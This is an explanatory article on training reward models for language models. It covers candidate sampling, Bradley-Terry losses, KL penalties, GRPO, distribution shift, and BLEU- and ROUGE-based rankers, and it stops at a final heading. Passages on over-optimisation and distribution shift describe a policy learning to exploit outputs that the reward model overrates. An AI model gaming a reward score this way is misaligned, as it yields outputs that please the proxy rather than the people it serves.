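# Training reward models on generated candidates and reference examples, and the biases that arise when they rank outputs

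## How a reward model ranks candidate outputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a single number, the score, which is supposed to be higher for better outputs. Developers train reward models because nobody has written a formula for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as replies that are helpful rather than evasive, even though most readers can recognize it. The approach spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release and warns that the score is "at best a proxy objective" for what people want.

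### One prompt, four candidates

Suppose a user asks a language model, called the policy, why bread dough rises. The policy writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so four runs on the same prompt will usually produce four different answers, called candidates. Say the first explains yeast and carbon dioxide clearly, the second gets the chemistry right but rambles, the third says the oven's heat makes the dough rise, and the fourth is correct but terse. The reward model reads the prompt with one candidate at a time and might give the four candidates scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.9.

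The simplest use of these scores is to show the user the first candidate and discard the rest. This is best-of-n sampling, here with n = 4. It leaves the policy unchanged and requires n times as much generation per answer. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Reranking keeps the whole list and sorts it by score (first, fourth, second, third), which suits a system that passes several candidates to a later step.

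Developers can also use the scores to train the policy. In rejection sampling, they collect the top candidates over many prompts and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. Lambert puts the usual number at 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Reinforcement learning also uses the bad candidates, lowering the probability of outputs that scored badly and raising the probability of those that scored well. It then samples again from the updated policy and repeats the process many times.

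### The network behind the score

Most reward models are language models with a small part replaced. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard construction, in which a pre-trained language model processes the prompt and output as one sequence. At each position, the model's last layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, normally used to predict the next token. The reward model takes the vector at the final position, the only one computed from the entire text, and multiplies it by a learned column of weights, called a head, to produce a single number. Training adjusts both the head and the language model beneath it.

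The reward model scores the finished output as a whole, so a single score covers both a good opening and a ruined ending. Its only inputs are the prompt and the output. If the person who judged the output knew who was asking, or had looked something up, the model doesn't receive that information unless someone writes it into the prompt.

An alternative design, the generative reward model, has no scoring head. It is an ordinary language model that receives the prompt, two outputs and an instruction to say which is better, and answers "A" or "B". In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained generative and scalar reward models on the same preference data. The scalar kind did better on 1,000 held-out examples from that data, while the generative kind did better on 3,000 examples from RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They call the result preliminary. Their explanation is that a strong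 language model overfits easily when its only job is to map a text to a number, and that the messier task of reading two outputs at once reduces this overfitting.

The generative design needs two outputs to compare, but a ranker often has to score only one. Wang and colleagues therefore have the model write a second response for comparison. They present the pair in both orders, because such models tend to favour one position, and average the two probabilities that the candidate wins.

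*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a further type, the implicit reward model. Developers train the policy directly on comparisons, using a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), then score an output by how much more probable that training made it. The survey finds that these scores generally rank outputs less well than those of an explicit reward model. From here on, "reward model" means the scalar kind unless otherwise stated.

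### Where the training labels come from

An untrained scoring head assigns scores that are unrelated to output quality. To train it, developers need examples of outputs labeled as better or worse, and these labels come from three sources.

A reference is an output taken as good. A human expert typically writes it, though sometimes a large, well-trained model does (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). A reference becomes a label once there is a rule for comparing candidates with it. Machine translation has long had such a rule, BLEU, which measures how similar a machine's translation is to a human one.

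When a question has a definite answer, a rule or model called a verifier can label each candidate as correct or incorrect. For a mathematics problem, the verifier might extract the candidate's final answer, check whether it is equivalent to the answer in the dataset, and return 1 if it is or 0 if it is not.

The bread question has no answer key, and an explanation can be good without resembling any particular reference. For prompts like this, developers use raters, the people or models that judge outputs. Xiao and Zhu describe three formats, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs, gives each output a mark, or ranks a list. They treat pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common. Different raters give inconsistent marks to similar outputs, and a network trained on those marks learns the inconsistency too, even though marks seem to carry more information than comparisons.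 Human raters are also expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs.

The source of a label does not determine the training method. Lambert points out that a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem can form a training pair, and that a model trained on such pairs is still a pairwise preference model, even though no rater expressed a preference.

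### From comparisons to scores

A comparison only says that A beat B. To get from there to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores produce choices. For a prompt x and outputs A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to an older idea in the study of consumer choice. Applied here, the idea is that a rater perceives each output's true score plus random noise and picks the output with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the logistic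 formula follows exactly. Under this model, raters will therefore disagree, most often about outputs of nearly equal quality.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The first two answers about bread have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the probability that a rater prefers the first at σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the rater did prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A pair ranked in the wrong order therefore produces a gradient more than twice as large as the same pair in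 the right order, and a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces almost none.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as any other pair with a difference of 0.8, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Related losses fit a whole ranked list at once instead of one pair.

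Xiao and Zhu note that a reward model is trained on pairs of outputs but scores each output separately. Ranking 30 candidates therefore takes 30 runs of the network, whereas comparing every pair would take 435. The resulting order also can't contain a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Human preferences sometimes do contain such cycles, which a single score per output can't represent.

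### Training the policy on the scores

A policy that trains on nothing but the score tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from the starting policy, the copy of itself from before reinforcement learning began. In the formulation of Zeng and colleagues, training maximises

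average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an output than the starting policy does, and β sets the price. (Many papers call the starting policy the "reference model". It has nothing to do with reference answers.)

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each candidate's score with those of other candidates for the same prompt. It samples a group of candidates, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each candidate. The four bread answers have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so their advantages are 1.14, −0.26, −1.50 and 0.62, and training makes the second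 answer less likely even though its raw score was positive. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second network to estimate the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. Implementations vary. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier.

### Scoring with and without a reference

A reference-based score depends on the prompt, the candidate and a reference answer. Examples include BLEU and the reward in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which is 1 if the output is equivalent to the dataset's answer and 0 otherwise. A reference-free score, such as the scalar reward model's, depends only on the prompt and the candidate.

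Ranking candidates against a reference answer is usually preferable, because checking whether a candidate says 42 when the answer is 42 is far easier than checking whether 42 is right. References are often available during training, since developers choose the prompts and can choose ones that come with answers. A policy that learns mathematics by GRPO on such a dataset needs no learned reward model, because its outputs can be scored against the answer key.

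At deployment, the reward model has no reference answers, because users bring new prompts and don't know the answers themselves. If the system did hold a trusted answer to the exact question, it could return that answer and skip the ranking. Some users supply a partial check, such as tests with a request for code, but a general-purpose ranker cannot rely on this. In Wang and colleagues' method, the reward model itself generates a response to compare candidates with, but nobody has established that this response is good.

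A ranker can therefore learn from references only before it ranks anything. One example is the outcome reward model, which Lambert describes for reasoning tasks. Developers sample solutions to problems with known answers and use those answers to label each solution correct or incorrect. They then train a language model to predict that label at every token from the problem and the solution so far, without including the known answer in the input. To rerank solutions to a new problem, they give the model the problem and each finished solution, then combine its token-by-token probabilities into one score, for example by taking the mean or the minimum.

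The ranker has to predict the outcome of a check that it cannot carry out, using only the prompt, the candidate and what its weights retain from training, and this limits what it can learn. For a sum with the working shown, that information may be enough, because any error is visible in the working. For a question about who won a particular village election, the ranker may have no basis for choosing between two outputs that differ only in the winner's name. It will still score both, and best-of-n will keep the one with the higher score.

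## Sampling the candidates a reward model learns from

Developers choose which outputs to generate before anyone labels them, and this choice limits what a reward model can learn from the labels. A good policy produces competent answers, but a reward model trained only on clear answers paired with nonsense may rank competent answers almost at random.

### Policy, number of candidates and temperature

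The most direct source of candidates is the policy that the reward model will later score. Candidates from that policy are on-policy, and those from elsewhere, such as a stronger model or a public dataset of outputs from many models, are off-policy. The distinction is not strict. Lambert counts preference data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, because closely related models write in similar ways. He considers the best source to be the checkpoint from which the next stage of training starts. He also notes that many new projects use an off-the-shelf reward model to avoid collecting human data. Such a model has usually learned from candidates that are off-policy for the project.

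On-policy sampling rarely produces excellent outputs. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, a developer needs 200 samples on average to find two excellent ones to compare. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason to use candidates from stronger models, though they also found the practice risky.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates sampled per prompt. Four candidates make 6 pairs, and 16 make 120. Raters can seldom label every pair, so researchers with a fixed labeling budget choose between labeling more pairs per prompt and covering more prompts. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew the minimum of two candidates for each of 5,000 medical prompts, which gave one pair per prompt.

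The sampling temperature, T, controls how much the candidates differ. The policy computes a number for every possible next token, and the sampler divides these numbers by T before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so every candidate for a prompt is the same and there is nothing to compare. A high temperature gives more variety but also more mistakes, and a reward model can learn to detect mistakes that the policy would rarely make at the temperature used in deployment.

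### A mixed pool of Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The Reddit users had also written short summaries of their own posts, which served as references. Paid raters made 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

The candidates came from supervised models of several sizes, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling with n between 8 and 512. Of the 64,709 comparisons in the paper's breakdown by source, 28,242 (44%) compared a model's summary with the reference, 26,831 (41%) compared two summaries from the same policy, and 9,636 compared summaries from different policies. The team had no systematic plan for this mixture. They chose whatever sources seemed best at the time and thought a simpler approach would probably have worked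 as well.

After training, the reward model's scores were shifted so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The shift doesn't change any ranking, but it makes scores easier to read, since a positive score means the model rates a summary above the average reference.

The mixture also affected how reliable the labels were. Two researchers comparing a supervised model's summary with the reference agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed only about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance, when both summaries were high-temperature samples from one reinforcement learning policy, even though these pairs are closest to the comparisons a ranker makes in practice.

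Temperature also differed between stages. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at 0.7 for best-of-n but at 0 for their final human evaluations, because 0 gave better summaries. The evaluated summaries therefore came from a different distribution than those in the training pool, even when the policy was the same.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

After generating the candidates, developers choose which ones to compare. Suppose the scores of the four bread answers, 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.9, are their true quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the best answer to the worst 82% of the time. They would prefer the best to the second best only 57% of the time, so 43% of the labels on that pair would favor the worse answer.

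Pairing candidates at random produces a mixture of wide and narrow gaps in quality. Pairing the best candidate with the worst gives cleaner labels, but requires guessing which is which before the raters see them. The guess usually has to come from an earlier reward model or an LLM judge, whose mistakes affect which comparisons the new model learns from.

Pairs with clean labels can still have limited value. A reward model can separate a good explanation of yeast from an incoherent one by checking for fluency, and once it does so reliably, it learns almost nothing more from such pairs. To learn why one fluent answer is better than another, it needs hard negatives, which are rejected outputs almost as good as the preferred ones. But when the two outputs are nearly tied, raters often disagree about which is better, so each pair carries little information.

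Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping labels that raters gave with low confidence generally made their reward models less accurate, although these labels were less useful than confident ones. Their final models could detect quite small differences. When raters made minimal edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of human raters preferred it 84.1% of the time. The reward models agreed with raters only 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback, but even researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of this kind.

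Zhang and colleagues measured the same difficulty with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks one by one. The original rubrics gave the higher score to the output GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but in only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so the 40.3% is not necessarily worse than chance. Criteria broad enough to sort weak answers often gave strong answers the same score or ranked them in the wrong order.

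They then asked a language model to revise each rubric after reading two outputs. A pair from a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised accuracy on the harder test to 45.8%, while a pair from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised it to 42.2%. The weaker pair helped more on the easier test, because each pair improved the rubric's ability to distinguish outputs of similar quality to its own. Accuracy on the harder test reached 49.2% with four strong pairs and 47.9% with four pairs drawn from 16 different models. Diversity therefore did not improve accuracy on that test, but it did improve the policy trained on the scores.

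The level matters because the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting policy's probability of each output by exp(score / β). An error among the highest-scoring outputs therefore changes the policy far more than an error among the lowest.

Making every negative as hard as possible can leave the order of some answers undetermined. If raters compare the clear bread answer only with the rambling one, and the wrong answer only with the terse one, the labels don't show whether the rambling answer beats the terse one. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend this idea to neural networks. They call comparisons well connected if any two scoring functions that differ on the test outputs also differ on the compared pairs. Training can then rule out the wrong function. If the comparisons are poorly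 connected, both functions fit the data and the choice between them is arbitrary.

They tested this in a synthetic problem with 16 items and known true scores, varying whether the rejected items tended to have low scores (easy negatives) or high ones (hard negatives). Both extremes reduced connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another experiment, they widened the gaps between the true scores without changing the order. This helped most when there were few comparisons and mattered less as the data grew, so a developer who wants fine distinctions will probably need more labels. A chatbot has far more than 16 possible answers, and the study does not provide a method for choosing negatives in that setting.

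A popular way to make hard pairs is to edit a bad output into a good one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this makes the two outputs dependent in a way that the Bradley-Terry model may fail to represent.

Ranking outputs correctly is also not quite enough to train a policy well. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model trained the policy less well than some less accurate models did, because its scores varied too little across the policy's own outputs to give the policy much to learn from.

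### When the policy moves

Suppose the starting policy's answers about bread contain between zero and two technical terms, and raters prefer the answers with two. The reward model learns to score technical terms highly, which is correct for every answer in its training data. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with more terms more probable, and the policy soon writes answers with six terms, then ten. The reward model was not trained on any comparisons involving such answers, but it still scores them, and the scores may keep rising after readers have stopped understanding the text.

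This is distribution shift. The reward model is the same, but training has moved the policy toward outputs with high scores that nobody checked. The KL penalty slows this movement, and Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to keep the policy near outputs like those the reward model was trained on. As they weakened the penalty, raters at first preferred the resulting summaries, then liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

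Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that standard training finds the reward model with the lowest average loss on pairs from the starting policy, whereas scoring the current policy requires the one with the lowest average loss on the current policy's pairs. These are generally different models, except at the first training step, when the two policies are the same. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not remove the difference.

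They assume that the network cannot reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited data from the starting policy would be enough, since a language model gives every output some probability. In practice, data is finite and the improbable outputs never appear in it. In a toy problem with a deliberately small network, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's actions fell quickly as the policy moved, and true reward improved and then declined.

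### Fresh comparisons and reused ones

The direct remedy is to sample from the new policy, ask raters to compare the results, and retrain. Stiennon and colleagues did this in large batches, training each successive reward model on all the comparisons collected so far: 10,790, then 41,914, 47,145 and 64,709. Of the 17,564 comparisons in the last batch, 8,665 were between two summaries from the same policy, which had been trained on the previous reward model's scores. Almost half of the new labels therefore covered the kind of summaries that the old scores had trained the policy to write.

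When data is collected in rounds, raters' standards can drift between batches. To check for this, the team included comparisons between a supervised model and the references in most batches, and found that the preference rate stayed roughly constant. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data along the way, so their results do not isolate the benefit of fresh candidates.

New labels cost money and time, and Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without them by reweighting the old ones. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write output A and three times as likely to write output B, the comparison between A and B counts six times as much in the loss. In general the weight is

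w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)],

where π(A) is the probability that a policy produces A for the given prompt. They retrained the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 reinforcement learning samples and moved the KL penalty's anchor from the starting policy to the most recent one.

A larger reward model, rather than human raters, labeled the training pairs and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy trained by ordinary PPO beat the references 62.9% of the time, and the new method raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The new method also beat the standard method in five other combinations of model and task, with one run each. With GPT-4.1 nano as both rater and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

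It is hard to say how much of this came from the reweighting. In a separate single-run test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the change of KL anchor 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the new anchor alone gave about two thirds of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating, so a pair that is a million times more probable under the new policy than under the original counts only about 1.4% more. The method also needs the probability that the original policy gave to every training output, which a mixed pool with human-written references does not supply.

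Another approach, Reward Learning on Policy, samples candidates from the current policy, adds model-generated preference labels and retrains the reward model. When Ackermann and colleagues compared it with their own method, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. This is weak evidence against the approach because they had to write their own implementation, but it illustrates that new candidates help only if something can judge them reliably. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps the old labels and continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's outputs during PPO. In its experiments, training was faster and true reward was higher than with a fixed reward model.

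### Measurements of on-policy and off-policy data

Zhang and colleagues directly compared two sources of candidates for training a reward model. For each medical prompt, they sampled two outputs at a temperature of 1.0, either from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better output. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these choices, then used its scores to train the policy with GRPO. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and HealthBench is a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

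| Source of the training pairs | Pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| On-policy | 5,000 | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Off-policy | 5,000 | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

On-policy pairs did better on both measures, even though the off-policy outputs came from a far better model. The off-policy reward model still delivered about four fifths of the on-policy model's HealthBench gain. Combining the two sets raised the win rate and left HealthBench unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the off-policy pairs taught superficial features that an LLM judge rewards. They may be right, but the combined set was also twice as large, and they did not test an on-policy set of the same size (10,000 pairs).

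They acknowledge that off-policy data can work at a much larger scale and cite reward models trained on up to 20 million samples. One is from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports that policies trained on the model's scores outperformed both the official instruction-tuned models and policies trained with earlier reward models of similar size. A large and varied pool probably contains many outputs that resemble those of any given policy. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO results dropped sharply when a reward model's training prompts or base model did not match the policy's.

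The content of the training data matters as well as its scale. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy, and training on SHP gave 78.4%. The two safety-focused datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, gave 74.8% and 74.0%, and their comparisons were also less well connected to the test outputs. Both the prompts and the candidates differed between datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to the candidates alone.

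Many other recent measurements use DPO, with no separate reward model. They are indirect evidence about rankers, since the pairs in DPO must teach the policy to write as well as to judge. In *CroCo* (2026), the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own outputs. When it trained on outputs from aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, though aya-3B is also much smaller than EuroLLM-9B.

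In contrast, *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a Mistral model with only supervised training reached a clearly higher win rate when trained on off-policy pairs from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than on its own outputs. On-policy pairs were better for models that already had full instruction tuning. A weak policy has more to gain from answers it could not have written. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise found that off-policy pairs can work better early in preference training and on-policy pairs later, although on-policy pairs were better throughout for Llama-3.

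The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) changed only the source of the pairs. On-policy data helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones such as creative writing. If the same holds for reward models, on-policy sampling helps least on open-ended tasks, where developers most need a learned score because a verifier can often check mathematical answers but not creative writing.

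## Similarity to a reference as the training target

When a prompt comes with a reference, the cheapest way to label each candidate is to measure how closely it resembles the reference. A computer can do this in milliseconds, so a developer can turn an existing collection of translations, summaries or answers into training data without paying raters. But the scores can be too low for good answers that look nothing like the reference and too high for bad answers that are almost identical to it.

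### Measures of similarity

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula, which for runs of up to four words is

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄).

Here pₙ is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word that occurs once in the reference can match only once, so repeating it doesn't add matches. The weights are usually 1/4 each, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four fractions. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the candidate's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without this penalty, a candidate could score well by containing only the few words most likely to match.

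Suppose the reference answer to the question about bread is "yeast turns sugar into gas that makes the dough rise". The candidate "heat turns sugar into gas that makes the dough rise" is wrong, but it has the same length as the reference and matches it on 9 of 10 single words, 8 of 9 pairs, 7 of 8 triples and 6 of 7 runs of four, so its BLEU is 0.88. Another candidate, "bread expands because microbes ferment its sugars and release carbon dioxide", is a good paraphrase, but its BLEU is 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

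ROUGE, the usual measure in summarization, emphasizes recall, the fraction of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE scores the bread answers wrongly in the same two ways.

Another problem with BLEU as a training label is that its designers meant it for whole collections of text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that it has undesirable properties on single sentences. For example, a sentence with no matching run of four words scores zero however many single words match, unless the software adds a small correction. The paper therefore used a variant called GLEU as its reward. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower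 of the two.

BERTScore compares words by meaning rather than spelling. A language model computes a vector for each word in its context, and the measure pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Microbes" can partly match "yeast", so the paraphrase no longer scores zero. But the answer about heat still has nine nearly perfect matches, so its one wrong word lowers the average only slightly.

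Other measures are trained networks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, point out that overlap measures treat synonyms such as "utilize" and "use" as errors. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET handle synonyms better, but training them requires human ratings, which are scarce. Wang and colleagues instead had ChatGPT rate outputs from one to five stars and trained small models on the ratings, some with a reference in the input and some without.

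In their tests, ratings made better training data than rankings, even though different raters often score inconsistently. The inconsistency did show up when they combined ChatGPT's ratings with those of a second model, text-davinci-003. The correlation with human judgments on a summarization benchmark was 0.397, compared with 0.442 for ChatGPT's ratings alone. They suspect that the two models used the scale differently.

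### Training a ranker to work without the reference

Developers can use these measures to train a ranker that works without a reference. They calculate each candidate's similarity to the reference, then train a network to predict those similarities, or their order, from the prompt and candidate alone.

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, did this for translation. Their translation model produced 50 candidates per sentence by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step instead of drawing words at random. They converted the candidates' BLEU scores into a probability distribution over the list:

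target(i) = exp(BLEUᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(BLEUⱼ / T).

The temperature T works as it does in sampling. For three candidates with BLEU scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 and T = 0.1, the target probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The same formula, without the division by T, turns the ranker's scores into probabilities, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two distributions.

If the ranker initially scores all three candidates equally, each has a probability of 0.33. The gradient on each score is the difference between the ranker's probability and the target. A training step therefore raises the first score in proportion to 0.37 and lowers the second and third in proportion to 0.07 and 0.30. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with a soft label. The first candidate's target probability of winning is σ((0.40 − 0.30) / 0.1) = 0.73, instead of the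 1 that a recorded win would give.

In practice, Lee and colleagues rescaled the BLEU scores within each list so that the best candidate scored 1 and the worst 0, and set T to 0.5. The three candidates above would then have targets of 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Rescaling improved the results by 0.4 BLEU points (on the usual scale of 0 to 100), but it removes information about absolute quality. The best of 50 terrible translations gets the same rescaled score as the best of 50 excellent ones. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) instead trained a copy of the translation model to predict the BLEU score itself. *Energy-Based Reranking* (2020) trained a scorer to put sampled translations in the same order as their BLEU scores.

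On German-to-English test sets, the translation model's first choice scored 27.7 BLEU, and choosing with the ranker's help raised this to 31.5. Picking the candidate with the highest BLEU, which requires the reference, would have given 37.4, so the ranker achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. For English to Tamil, where the translation model was much weaker, the score rose only from 6.0 to 6.4.

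Human raters also saw a modest improvement. Lee and colleagues asked them to compare translations of 750 sentences from a version of the system that added scores from noisy-channel decoding, a rival reranking method. Its translations were better than the translation model's first choice on 149 sentences, worse on 82, and within five points out of 100 on the rest. Compared with noisy-channel decoding alone, they were better on 123 and worse on 108, a difference small enough to be chance.

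Removing the German sentence from the ranker's input lowered the BLEU score on validation data by only 0.2 points. Without the German, the ranker can only score whether the output looks like a good English translation of something, so it probably helped mostly by improving fluency. The full system still used the German, because Lee and colleagues combined the ranker's score with the translation model's probability for each candidate.

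Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, made the generating model do the ranking. A summarization model already assigns a probability to every summary, and they trained it to assign higher probabilities to summaries with higher ROUGE scores. The score f is the logarithm of the summary's probability, adjusted for length, and the loss for each pair is

loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin),

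where the margin grows with the distance between the two in the ROUGE ranking. A pair stops contributing once the better summary leads by the full margin.

Before this training, the model gave its best candidate a higher probability than its worst only 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards it did so 79.6% of the time. But the best and worst candidates are the easiest pair to rank. Over a full list of 16 of its own candidates, the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to only 0.18. On 16 candidates from a different model, it rose from 0.12 to 0.28.

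Even this weak ranking ability was useful. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of beams from 4 to 100, the original model's ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.3 to 42.8, because its scores did not separate the good new candidates from the bad ones. With the same increase, the retrained model's ROUGE-1 score rose from 47.8 to 48.2.

Comparing candidates also removed a flaw that the original model had learned from the references. The phrase "click here", left over from web pages, appears in 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries in the test set. The original model wrote it in 96 summaries, but the retrained model never did, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores.

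A ranker of this kind scores candidates without access to the reference. If it is trained to predict similarity itself with a squared-error loss, its best prediction is the candidate's average similarity to the references people might have written for the prompt. Suppose 70% of writers would explain rising bread with the word "yeast" and 30% with "microbes", and a candidate scores 1 for making the same choice as the reference and 0 otherwise. A perfectly trained ranker would give "yeast" 0.7 and "microbes" 0.3, although both are correct. Training on many examples averages out the effect of which references happened to be in the dataset, but the preference for the usual wording remains.

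### BLEU compared with reward models for chatbots

Chatbot answers vary much more than translations and summaries, which stay close to a source text. Few researchers expected BLEU to be useful for judging chatbot answers until Chang and colleagues tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs. They took about 900 prompts for which the user had preferred one output. Since the dataset has no references, they had several language models write them, then counted how often the user preferred the output with the higher BLEU score.

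With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data agreed 76.7% of the time. *BLEUBERI* gives two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. With 900 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU may be slightly worse than the reward models or about equal to them.

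Always choosing the longer output agreed with users 65.1% of the time, so a fairer measure of BLEU is how far it exceeds that baseline. Using the 77.6% figure, BLEU achieved roughly three quarters of the larger reward model's improvement over the baseline. Part of BLEU's success also comes from length, through its brevity penalty, but neither the penalty nor the n-gram fractions reached high agreement alone.

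Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the outputs under comparison, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote references, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78).

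On a larger set of 18,219 examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions may share little text and a single wrong digit can ruin a solution that otherwise matches the reference. The good result on writing is harder to explain, since a request for a poem has many acceptable answers. One possible explanation is that the reference and the preferred output share a format and length even when they share little content.

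BLEU also seems to measure something that reward models don't. The average of the two, after they were put on the same scale, agreed with users more often than either alone. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the world's population in 2000 in two languages. The better output got a higher BLEU score partly because its language headings and the correct figure, 6.1 billion, matched the reference.

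### Training a policy on BLEU

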